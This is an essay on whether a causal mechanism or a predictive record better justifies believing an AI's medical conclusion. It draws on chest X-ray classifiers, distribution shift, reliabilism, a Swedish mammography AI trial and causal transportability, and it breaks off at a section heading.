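# Causal understanding and predictive accuracy as grounds for believing an AI's conclusion

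## What it means to trust a mechanism or a record

People often have to rely on conclusions they cannot check, so they look to the source for a reason to believe them. A human expert usually explains how the thing in question works and why the conclusion follows. A machine-learning system, which is software that forms its own prediction rule from a large set of examples, more often comes with a record of how often its past predictions were correct, while nobody can follow how it gets from input to answer. Doctors and philosophers of science disagree about whether the causal explanation or the record gives the better reason for belief. The disagreement becomes hard to avoid when an expert and a system reach opposite conclusions about the same case.

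Suppose a patient with a cough and a fever has a chest X-ray. The radiologist finds no pneumonia and can explain why. Pneumonia fills the air spaces of the lung with fluid, which blocks more of the beam than air does, so an infected area shows up as a white patch. The only pale area on this film is where two ribs cross. A classifier (software that sorts images into categories) labels the same film as pneumonia. In tests it has separated pneumonia patients from others better than radiologists did, but not even its builders can trace how it got from the pixels to this label. The patient's doctor reads X-rays poorly and must decide tonight which report to believe.

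### The radiologist's ground

The radiologist appeals to a mechanism, meaning the parts and causal steps that produce an outcome. Philosophers have proposed many stricter definitions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) uses a minimal one: organized parts whose activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. Its example is the greenhouse effect, in which sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the Earth, the Earth gives off infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb that radiation, which keeps the heat in.

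Mechanistic reasoning is the step from such an account to a claim about what will happen. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, describes it as a chain of inferences that runs from a treatment, through the relevant mechanisms, to an outcome that matters to patients. He insists that even a true description of a mechanism is evidence only if the reasoner also knows what each part does once somebody intervenes and has covered all the mechanisms that bear on the outcome. The paediatrician Benjamin Spock reasoned that a baby on its back may vomit, inhale the vomit and die, so babies should sleep on their fronts. Parents followed this advice until studies showed that babies should sleep on their backs, as Aronson (2016) recounts in *When I use a word . . . Mechanisms and evidence*. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* reserves the term "mechanistic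 reasoning" for inferences supported by evidence of the mechanism, as opposed to a psychologically compelling story, though the two can look much the same to a doctor.

Spock's reasoning was informal, and so is the radiologist's. An informal chain of reasoning can be long and detailed without including any numbers. Howick describes the chain that supported hormone therapy after menopause: the body absorbs the oestrogen, the oestrogen binds to receptors on cells, blood fats fall, vessels widen, clotting becomes less likely, and so women should have fewer heart attacks and strokes. A randomized trial in 2002 suggested that the hormones did harm instead, at least to women over 60. The chain didn't include how large each effect was, or whether some other effect of the drug might outweigh them all.

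Explicit mechanistic models put the causal account into equations. A simple one gives the concentration of a drug in the blood after an injection:

C(t) = (D / V) · e^(−kt)

Here D is the dose, V the volume of fluid through which the drug spreads, k the rate at which the body removes it, and t the time since the injection. With 500 mg in 50 litres, the concentration starts at 10 mg per litre. If the body removes half of the drug every six hours, the concentration should be 5 mg per litre after six hours and 2.5 after twelve. A blood sample can show that this prediction is wrong. Physics-based weather models do the same on a much larger scale. They use equations for the movement, heat and moisture of the air to produce a forecast, which can be checked against the next day's weather.

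Anyone who runs an explicit model's equations with the same inputs gets the same answer, so the model builds up its own predictive record. Informal reasoning rarely does, unless someone tracks how its predictions turn out. *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (2010) accepts mechanistic reasoning as evidence when the chain has no gaps and allows for the complexity of the body, and writing the chain as equations at least makes gaps easier to find. Because explicit models differ from informal reasoning in this way, a list of failed medical theories is little evidence against physics-based forecasting, and the success of weather forecasts is no reason to believe a physician's informal explanation about hormones.

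### The classifier's ground

A source's predictive record is how often its past predictions were correct, and under which conditions. The usual summary for a medical classifier is the AUC ("area under the curve"). The classifier gives each patient a score, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the ranking is perfect.

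Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* discusses a network that guessed sexual orientation from dating-site photographs and reached an AUC of 91% for men when it had five pictures of each. This means that, given one gay and one straight man, the network ranked the pair correctly 91% of the time. That is a much easier task than labelling people correctly one at a time in a population where the two groups differ greatly in size. The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it. A doctor therefore cannot learn from a model's AUC how likely it is that a patient has pneumonia. For that she needs the model to be calibrated, which means that about 70% of patients with a score of 70% turn out to be ill.

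She also needs to know where the score comes from. Internal validation tests a model on new cases from the same source as its training data, such as other patients at the same hospital. External validation uses cases from a different source. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that good performance on the developers' own test set often fails to carry over to the clinic because the data differ. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies that adapted large general-purpose models to medical images. They could confirm independent external validation in 173 of them, or 24.5%, and found evidence on calibration or uncertainty in 10. Even good performance at one outside hospital may not show that a model will work at others. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why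 do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, describe a familiar pattern in which adding a second site's data to the training set restores performance there, but performance is nearly random again at a third site.

One reason for such failures is that models rely on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the answer in the training data but are not what the task is about and may stop working elsewhere. If most of the wolf photographs have snow, a classifier meant to tell wolves from dogs can succeed by detecting snow. On a chest X-ray, the cue might be something in the image that reveals which hospital took it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions.

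Lasko and colleagues dislike the suggestion of cheating in the word "shortcut". A training algorithm has no access to its designers' intentions and uses whatever patterns help. Radiologists, too, want to know who ordered the film and why. This seems right, and it means that a cue is a shortcut only relative to a purpose, but the doctor still has to worry about whether the cue works for her patient.

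### Unreadable models and unknown causes

"Opaque" can mean several things. A person refused a credit card usually doesn't know how the system decided, but *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) notes that this can happen with any data-driven decision, with or without AI, and somebody at the bank may know. Facchini and Termine go further and treat opacity as varying with the users and their purposes. The classifier in the example is opaque in a strong sense because even its builders cannot follow how it gets from input to output.

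Opacity in this sense is a property of the model, and a model can be opaque or readable whether or not anyone knows the mechanism in the world. Sullivan describes a network that sorts photographs of moles into melanomas and harmless ones. Nobody can read the network, but dermatologists know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. Deep Patient, a network that predicts future illnesses from medical records, is equally unreadable, and the causes of those illnesses are often obscure as well. It predicts schizophrenia better than competing models do, but medicine has no settled account of why particular people develop the disorder. Readable models differ in the same way. The drug equation above fits on one line, and physiology explains why it works. An anaesthetist's dosing table is just as easy to follow, but Howick lists general anaesthesia among the treatments whose mechanism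 researchers still do not understand well.

Sullivan uses the melanoma network and Deep Patient to argue that opacity is not the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model. The two networks are about equally opaque, but scientists can learn much more about the disease from the melanoma network because so much independent evidence connects its inputs to the disease. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, replies that these models already have an empirical connection to the world through their data. Jensen attributes the problem instead to "mechanism uncertainty", a lack of knowledge about the causal mechanism behind the pattern a model has found. For somebody who only wants to know whether to believe a prediction, Jensen's description seems more useful because it allows for a well-supported prediction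 with no known cause.

However, McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that in data with very many indirect measurements, a large number of incompatible mechanisms would produce practically the same observed relations. Therefore, neither accurate predictions nor a coherent explanation, including one written by a language model, shows that anyone has found the right mechanism.

The pneumonia case is like the melanoma case, because medicine knows how pneumonia whitens an X-ray. But nobody knows whether the classifier's score depends on that whiteness or on something else that happened to accompany pneumonia in the training X-rays. A doctor using Deep Patient to predict schizophrenia would be in a different position, because no expert could offer a full causal account to compare with the prediction. A known cause also doesn't make an opaque model safe to use everywhere. Developers trained the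 melanoma network mainly on white skin, and Sullivan notes that it is unreliable on other skin tones.

### Four ways in which conditions can differ

The skin-tone problem is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which people trained or tested a model and those in which they use it. A model estimates P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome Y, such as a disease, given an input X, such as an image. That estimate can go wrong in several ways.

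The inputs may differ between a model's development and its use. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate-cancer model developed on scans of mostly younger men from a high-resolution research scanner, then used in clinics with weaker scanners and older patients. The distribution of inputs, P(X), has changed. Textbook treatments of this "covariate shift" assume that P(Y|X), the distribution of outcomes given the inputs, stays the same, so a good enough model would still be right. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* recommends dropping that assumption, because some unmeasured factor may affect both the inputs and the outcome.

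The disease may be more or less common at a new site. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 cases in the test set from Duke University were malignant, against 27 of 103 at Emory University. If a classifier caught 90% of malignant masses and wrongly flagged 10% of benign ones, about 89% of its alarms would be correct at Duke, about 76% at Emory, and only about 8% in a screening programme where 1% of the masses are malignant. Its AUC could be identical in all three places. (The study's third dataset had 447 malignant cases out of 449, so any AUC there would depend on just two benign masses.) This kind of shift is often the easiest to correct, because Bayes' rule gives the correction if the disease looks the same everywhere and its frequency at the new site is known.

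The relation between input and outcome may itself change. Hospitals use census models to predict how many patients they will have. During the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, complications of the disease brought in more high-risk patients, while people with milder illness stayed away. The relation in the training data no longer held, and reweighting the old cases would not have restored it.

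Finally, the input may be unlike anything in the training data. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated this with medical images. The source data contained only images of adequate, good or excellent quality, and the new data contained only images of insufficient quality. Performance dropped considerably. Castro and colleagues say there are no guarantees about this kind of extrapolation.

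Real cases combine these changes. A change in prevalence usually changes the mix of inputs too, and a new hospital may bring a new scanner, older patients and different diagnostic habits at once. Castro and colleagues also point out that if nothing can be assumed about how the new conditions differ from the old, performance can be arbitrarily bad, however good it was before. Any predictive record therefore supports a new prediction only when combined with some belief about what has stayed the same.

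### The question

The doctor's problem is a real disagreement only if both sources are answering the same question. Lasko and colleagues describe a 1997 model that predicted which pneumonia patients would survive with usual hospital care. Researchers then applied it to the question of who could safely go home. Patients with asthma did well in the data because they were more likely to go straight to intensive care, but they would have been in much greater danger at home. A physician could have fully accepted the prediction that an asthmatic patient would survive with usual hospital care and still wanted to keep that patient in hospital.

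Believing a conclusion is also different from acting on it. The doctor may think the radiologist is probably right and still prescribe antibiotics, because a missed pneumonia does more harm than an unnecessary course of tablets. But belief and action are not completely separate. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, argues that the more harm an error could do, the more validation and transparency people should demand of a model before they draw conclusions from it.

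When a source with a causal account disagrees with a source that has a better predictive record, a person who can check neither conclusion directly has to decide which ground should carry more weight. One view is that the record is enough. This follows from reliabilism, the philosophical position that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. A second view is that belief requires a causal mechanism, because without one nobody can tell whether the past successes came from anything that also holds in the current case. A third is that the sources should be judged by how they perform when conditions change. On this view the important property is invariance, the tendency of a relation to stay the same across different circumstances and interventions.

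## The view that a good predictive record is enough

The doctor with two conflicting reports could believe whichever source has been right more often. Suppose the radiologist and the classifier have both judged the same 1,000 chest X-rays, and later tests showed that the classifier was right on 920 of them and the radiologist on 880. When they disagree about whether a patient has pneumonia, exactly one of them is right. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the classifier's lead of 40 comes entirely from the X-rays on which they disagree. If there were 100 of those, the classifier was right on 70 and the radiologist on 30. A person who knew nothing else should side with the classifier in the next disagreement, and she could see why without knowing anything about lungs or neural networks.

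The radiologist's explanation doesn't obviously change these odds. Presumably the radiologist could have explained most of the 120 wrong answers too.

### London's argument from medical practice

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London defended a view of this kind for medicine. He begins with why people want explanations from experts. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand, and the explanation deserves trust because engineers know most of what affects the outcome, such as the materials and the loads, and can quantify it. London accepts explanation as a ground for trust in fields like this.

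London next argues that medicine is rarely in the engineer's position. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have given lithium to steady patients' moods for about half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors trusted these drugs because patients got better. London traces the idea to Aristotle, who observed that people with long experience and no theory often get better results than people who know only the theory.

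Medicine has causal theories for many other treatments, but London argues that they are often incomplete or wrong. For example, a mistaken theory of how breast cancer returns led surgeons to prefer radical mastectomy for a long time. He concludes that the results of careful trials are often more reliable than the theories that prompted them.

He adds that doctors' own judgment is often opaque. Even after a trial has shown that a drug works, a doctor has to decide whether it will work for a patient who is older or sicker than the people in the trial. She weighs the patient's age and other illnesses using associations built up over years of practice. She may not be able to state those associations, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently.

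If this is right, a general rule that AI must explain its conclusions would hold software to a stricter standard than the rest of medicine. If the rule led a hospital to replace an accurate opaque model with a less accurate readable one, the hospital would miss more disease or order more unnecessary tests.

The argument is much stronger when doctors know little about the causes in question. It applies well to Deep Patient's predictions of schizophrenia but less well to the chest X-ray, because doctors know how pneumonia whitens the film.

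The comparison with lithium also supports AI less than it seems to. Doctors who prescribe lithium do not know how it works, but they can have causal evidence that it does. In a randomized trial, chance decides who receives the drug, so a large difference between the groups is good evidence that the drug caused it. A classifier can do well on a test on stored X-rays by using a shortcut, so someone who relies on its AUC may have neither a mechanism nor causal evidence. London's own conditions partly address this worry. He wants developers to validate a system on several datasets from varied settings, to specify the tasks for which it has proved accurate (much as regulators specify what a drug is for), and to compare it with standard care in prospective trials.

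London also draws an unusual lesson from the model that gave asthmatic pneumonia patients a low risk of death. He worries that people who can see an association in a readable model are tempted to treat it as a cause, and so use the prediction to answer the wrong question. This seems plausible, but a doctor who can see that a model predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma at least has a chance to notice that something is wrong.

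### From reliable processes to reliable software

Reliabilism provides a more general reason to accept a conclusion without an explanation, since it holds that a belief's justification depends only on how reliable the process behind it is. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) repeats an espresso machine comparison from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who developed a version of the view. An unreliable machine may produce one good cup by luck, but a good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next will be good too. The person drinking the coffee doesn't need to know how the machine works.

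According to traditional reliabilism, a doctor can be justified in believing a reliable machine's conclusion without knowing that the machine is reliable. Similarly, someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing there is a tree ahead without ever having had an eye test. This is little help to a doctor who has to choose between two sources, because she needs evidence about which is reliable.

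Durán and Formanek add this requirement in a theory that they call computational reliabilism. They developed it for computer simulations, which go through far more steps than any person could check. Researchers may believe a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, but they must be able to give reasons for thinking so. Durán and Formanek list four places to look for reasons:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements
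- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result
- the past successes and failures of the methods used
- the knowledge of experts

Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness with two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. The simulations agreed closely about when the epidemic would peak, but one had 5% to 10% more of the population affected. Their agreement is a better reason to believe the timing than the size, but it is not conclusive, since both simulations started from the same initial conditions and could have shared a mistake. Each reason may need support from further reasons, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain ends.

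Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, discuss trust in medical AI. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends computational reliabilism to machine learning and sorts the evidence for an algorithm's reliability, which he calls "reliability indicators", into three types. The first is technical performance, including accuracy, data handling, tolerance to changes of setting and the history of similar methods. The second is scientific practice: whether the algorithm uses accepted concepts, theories and causal structures, and whether people with the right expertise helped to build it. The third is social and covers the testing, replication and debate through which a community accepts or rejects an algorithm's results. No single indicator guarantees reliability, and Durán leaves open how to weigh them when they conflict.

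Durán's example of a system that does well is BenevolentAI, which used a graph of known relationships between genes, diseases and drugs to propose the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers then warned that baricitinib might weaken the body's defences against viruses, and the team behind the proposal largely accepted the concern. Durán also imagines a version of the system that finds its drug from patterns in data alone. He thinks researchers should not believe its suggestion just because the system made it, but could come to believe it after clinical trials and after relating it to what they know about the disease.

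Durán says explicitly that reliability is more than a track record, and he includes causal theory among its indicators, so computational reliabilism is not quite the view that a good record is enough. Someone who wants to rely on the record alone could still accept the indicators as indirect evidence of future success. For example, a well-made pump is a reason to expect good coffee from an espresso machine, but a long run of good cups under varied conditions could make up for not knowing about the pump.

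### An algorithm that labels people as criminals

Durán tests his view on a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people wanted by the police or convicted. The network sorted the faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with an AUC of 0.954. An AUC measures only how well a model ranks pairs, but Durán takes this one to mean that the network classified about 95% of people correctly.

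Wu and Zhang also retrained the network after assigning the labels at random, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve. This suggests that the original result reflected some real difference between the two sets of photographs, but it doesn't show that the difference had anything to do with criminality.

Now suppose someone could follow everything the network did. She sees that it measured the curve of a man's mouth and the distance between his eyes, combined these with other measurements, and labelled him "criminal". Durán's definition of justification through transparency requires a person to see how the algorithm reached its output and to have reason to believe that it really worked that way. She has both, so she would seem to be justified in believing that the man is a criminal. This is absurd, because the shape of a mouth doesn't make anybody a criminal, and who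 counts as one depends on the laws and on whom the police catch.

Durán's presentation of the example is a little confusing. He says that transparency justifies the belief, then argues that it cannot, because the functions that produced an output cannot also establish that it is true. Still, the example shows that knowing how an algorithm reached an answer is different from having a reason to think the answer is correct. A defender of transparency could fairly reply that people can reject the result because they see the role of the mouth, but they also need to know something about crime, which they cannot learn from the network's inner workings.

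Durán argues that the network fails mainly because it has no connection to what psychologists, criminologists and legal scholars know about crime. This challenges the view that a good predictive record is enough, because the network's record looked excellent. A defender of that view could reply that the record was not as good as it looked, since Wu and Zhang had fewer than 2,000 photographs and Durán himself doubts that the network would do as well on a larger and more diverse set.

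If it did, it might be reasonable to believe that a man with a high score is more likely than others to have a conviction. It would still not be reasonable to believe that he has a criminal's face or that he will commit a crime, because a record supports only the kind of claim on which somebody has scored the system, and nobody tested those claims.

### Reliable on which patients?

A predictive record covers some group of cases. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) treats reliability as a property of a process that people can repeat many times with the same task, procedure and AI system, not of a single verdict. But any single verdict is an instance of many processes. Suppose a classifier labels an elderly patient's X-ray from a portable machine. The label is an output of the classifier in general, of the classifier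 applied to elderly patients, and of the classifier applied to X-rays from portable machines. These processes can have different success rates, and it is difficult to say which one matters. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and statisticians face a similar one, the reference class problem.

Suppose the patient is over 80 and was too weak to leave her bed, so a technician took the X-ray with a portable machine. The 1,000 films from the start of this section might break down as follows:

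| Group of films | Number | Classifier right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All films | 1,000 | 920 (92%) | 880 (88%) |
| Patients over 80 | 150 | 135 (90%) | 129 (86%) |
| Portable machine | 100 | 70 (70%) | 80 (80%) |
| Patients over 80, portable machine | 20 | 11 (55%) | 16 (80%) |

The classifier has the better record overall but the worse one on portable films. All four rows are true of the same patient, so "believe whoever has the better record" implies both that the doctor should believe the classifier and that the doctor should not. Ferrario and colleagues raise a related problem for human-AI teams, whose good average performance can hide failures in subgroups.

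A reliabilist can reply that the doctor should use the narrowest group that makes a real difference to the success rate and still has enough cases to measure it. Here that is the group of portable films. The patient's age on its own changes little. The group in the last row is narrower, but it contains only 20 films, and 11 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate from about one third to three quarters. If the doctor kept narrowing the group, she would eventually be left with only tonight's film and a success rate of either 0% or 100%.

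This seems to be a good reply, but it relies on more than the record. Somebody has to decide which features to check, and if they check enough of them, such as age, sex, postcode and day of the week, some will appear to matter by chance. Doctors would check the type of machine first because they know it affects image quality, which is causal knowledge. But this is much less than knowing why this patient does or doesn't have pneumonia, and a second set of films could confirm that the machine matters. The radiologist's 88% is also an average, so the problem isn't unique to AI.

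*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that it is irrational to defer to a system that has not shown superior reliability in the relevant domain, or that does not account for "defeaters" that a competent person would recognize. A defeater is a fact that removes a reason for belief. The portable film can also be described in these terms, since learning that it came from a portable machine removes the doctor's reason to rely on the figure of 92%.

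In practice, the relevant reliability data may not exist. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects to computational reliabilism because hospitals and others already use machine learning for high-stakes decisions without anyone knowing whether the system or its user is more reliable. Software updates make this harder to determine, since a new version may not behave like the one on which the record is based.

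Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched, or nearly matched, the judgment of local doctors. This is weak evidence of error, because the local doctors could have been wrong, and Durán also notes reports of exaggerated claims about the system's abilities. Still, the disagreement is a good reason for a hospital in Seoul to ask for more than results from the United States.

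Even a success rate measured on the right group of cases may not be enough to justify believing an algorithm. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) responds to Paul Humphreys's objection that radical and egregious errors count against an algorithm's reliability however rare they are. If a classifier with 99% accuracy called a completely white lung healthy, a radiologist would wonder what it had been detecting in all the other films. A reliabilist could treat the error as evidence about how the classifier will behave on unfamiliar cases, but then the classifier's accuracy alone would no longer settle whether to believe it.

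### A randomized trial of AI in breast screening

The kind of evidence London asks for now exists for some uses of AI. One of the best examples is the Swedish MASAI trial, whose primary results Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a neural network called Transpara scored each one first.

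The score runs from 1 to 10. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* classes 1 to 7 as low risk, 8 and 9 as intermediate risk and 10 as high risk, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. In the trial, one radiologist read each low- or intermediate-risk examination and two read each high-risk one. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This is a demanding test because it counts cancers that both the software and the radiologists may have missed. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support (about 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (about 93 women).

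The investigators had decided in advance to call the new method "non-inferior" if they could rule out a rate of interval cancers more than 20% higher than the old method's. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method passed. But the confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a reduction in interval cancers. Some accounts suggest that it did. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), for example, credits AI-assisted screening with a 12% reduction.

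The evidence that AI support found more cancers at screening is stronger. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the first analysis of detection, which covered 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 for the full trial, and a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload.

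Gommers and colleagues report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it (sensitivity). In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (specificity).

Sensitivity is roughly the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it also rises if screening finds more tumours that would never have caused harm. In this trial, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. The European panel also notes that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit.

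This is a much stronger record than a high AUC on stored images, and obtaining it did not require explaining the network's reasoning. However, Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist who commented on the trial for Science Media Centre Spain, points out that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and radiologists of moderate to high experience. The investigators also had no data on race or ethnicity.

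The trial compared two workflows, and in neither did the software decide alone. A radiologist read every examination in the AI group and could see the software's marks, so the 80.5% is the result of the radiologists and the software working together. The results therefore don't show whom the doctor should believe when a radiologist and an AI system disagree. For the same reason, they cannot show what Ferrario and colleagues call complementarity, where a person with an AI system does better than either would alone.

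Disagreements may be common. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* applied the same software to Australian women's mammograms. Radiologists had recalled 728 women for further tests, and the software gave 798 its top score, but only about 265 women were in both groups. The radiologists had therefore recalled about 463 women with lower scores and had not recalled about 533 with the top score. A top score isn't a recommendation to recall someone, so these are not all conflicting diagnoses. The software failed to score another 296 examinations for technical reasons, and five of those were of women who had cancer.

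*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an alternative to the Swedish-style workflow. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, AI acted as an independent third reader, and the two radiologists did not see its results. If the AI score was high enough, the examination went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This comes closer to the doctor's problem, although the software could only send a case for discussion. To find out who is right when the software and the radiologists disagree, researchers would also have to follow the women whom nobody recalled, since a missed cancer might not be found until much later.

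## The view that a causal mechanism is needed

A classifier's record of accurate diagnoses can justify the belief that a particular X-ray shows pneumonia, but a hospital may also want to use the classifier on a different group of patients, let it decide who gets a bed, or rely on it for years. People who think a causal mechanism is needed can argue that each of these uses requires causal knowledge, which a record alone does not supply.

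### The Russo–Williamson thesis

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that medical researchers typically need two kinds of evidence to establish that one thing causes another. The first is evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to the effect, usually a correlation between the two. The second is evidence of a mechanism that could explain the correlation. Philosophers now call this the Russo–Williamson thesis. Its defenders intend it both as a description of how researchers established causal claims in the past and as advice on how to do it.

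Evidence of a mechanism and data on patients each make up for a weakness in the other. Patients who take a drug may recover more often only because doctors gave it to the healthier ones, and a known mechanism is a reason to think that the drug contributed to their recovery. But a real mechanism does not guarantee a benefit, as hormone therapy after menopause suggests, so researchers also need data on patients.

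The obvious objection to this view is that doctors knew that aspirin and lithium worked without knowing how. *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) describes two opposite attitudes among epidemiologists. The "mechanistic stance" is that researchers may infer a cause only if they have identified the mechanism behind the association. The "black box stance" is that they can and should infer causes from their evidence without worrying about mechanisms. The chapter argues that the mechanistic stance is a bad method. Other critics would keep a weaker version of the thesis, in which one of the two kinds of evidence can be enough.

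A defender could answer that the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, which a large randomized trial provides. The lithium example would then no longer be a counterexample, but the thesis would be much weaker, since doctors would not need to know what the mechanism is.

Russo and Williamson's thesis is also about causal claims, and "this patient has pneumonia" is a diagnosis, not a causal claim. Someone can therefore accept the thesis in full and still believe the classifier over the radiologist. People do have to make causal claims when they apply a result in a new place or act on it.

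### Carrying a result to a new population

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright distinguishes the claim that a treatment works somewhere from the claim that it will work for us. A good randomized trial supports the first claim, but a hospital needs the second. One way to get from the first to the second is simple induction, as when someone who has seen many white swans expects the next one to be white. Cartwright (2011) thinks this requires trials in many different populations, a reason to expect the result to carry over, and some account of how far it will carry. One good experiment is enough to generalize about the charge of an electron. Causal effects generalize much less dependably, because many causes produce their effects only when certain other factors are present.

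*Causal inference and random trials* (2013) sets out the argument that Cartwright and her co-author Jeremy Hardie want policymakers to give instead. Its premises are that the treatment worked there, that the same causal principle operates here, and that the "support factors", meaning the other things the treatment needs in order to work, are present for at least some people here. For example, text messages reminding patients to collect their tablets might work well in a city but fail in a village whose pharmacy opens once a week. Even a perfect trial in the city could have failed to show that pharmacy access matters, because everyone in it had a pharmacy nearby.

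*The limitations of randomized controlled trials in predicting effectiveness* goes further and calls external validity "the wrong idea". It argues that what usually carries over from a study to a new setting is a cause's "capacity", a stable tendency to contribute to an effect even when other causes hide it. For example, a drug can tend to lower blood pressure even in a patient whose blood pressure rises that month for some other reason. The paper notes that many guides to evidence give a policy their top grade if two good comparative studies support it. If capacities are what carry over, two such studies may be far from enough to show that the policy will work elsewhere.

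The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out mathematically when a result carries over. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to apply in New York, where people are older. If they measured the effect in each age group, the natural calculation is:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

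P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P* for those in New York. The outcome is y, the age group is z, and do(x) means that somebody sets the treatment to x, as in an experiment, rather than just observing who takes it. The formula multiplies the chance of the outcome in each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of the population of New York, and adds up the results.

Suppose a treatment raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points in young people and by 2 points in old people. (The formula gives the chance of recovery under one treatment, but the difference between two treatments averages the same way.) If 80% of people in Los Angeles are young, the average benefit there is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points. If 30% of people in New York are young, the average there should be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points. A New York hospital that used the Los Angeles figure would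 expect almost twice the actual benefit.

The calculation works only if the treatment has the same effect on New Yorkers and Angelenos of the same age. That is a causal assumption, and it would be false if, say, young New Yorkers were much more likely than young Angelenos to take another drug that blocked this one. The calculation also relies on age being something the treatment cannot change. If z were cholesterol and the treatment lowered it, weighting by New Yorkers' current levels would give the wrong answer, because the weights would have to reflect the levels they would have under treatment.

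Pearl and Bareinboim show how easily the first assumption fails by replacing age with skill in English. In their example, skill has no effect on recovery but is correlated with age, which nobody recorded. Suppose half the people in the Los Angeles trial were fluent, and all the fluent people were young. The fluent half gained 10 points on average. The other half gained only 6.8 because it included all the old people.

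If 90% of New Yorkers are fluent because they learn English earlier, and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the true benefit in New York is 8.4 points, as in Los Angeles. Weighting by fluency would give 9.7. Alternatively, fluency may depend on age in the same way in both cities, and New York may have fewer fluent people than Los Angeles because only 30% of its population is young. The true benefit is then 4.4 points, and weighting by fluency gives 7.4. The formula overstates the benefit by 1.3 points in the first case, where no adjustment is needed, and by 3 points in the second, where it adjusts too little.

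If nobody has recorded age, data on treatment, fluency and recovery cannot show which causal story is true. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that carrying an effect over from one population to another requires knowing the mechanisms through which the two came to differ. They draw a diagram of the causes and mark every variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. If every variable is marked, nothing learned in one population can be applied to the other.

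Knowing how two populations came to differ is still much less than knowing how the treatment works. A researcher can leave the equations in the diagram completely unspecified. Even if she doesn't know why the treatment helps young people more, she can use the formula if she has good reason to think the cities differ only in age.

She could also avoid the assumption by running a second trial in New York, which would measure the 4.4 points directly. If trials in ten cities found the same benefit in each age group, that record would itself be evidence that the benefit carries over to an eleventh. The argument therefore shows that people need causal assumptions about places where they haven't tested something, but not that they need the kind of detailed mechanism the radiologist offers.

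### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

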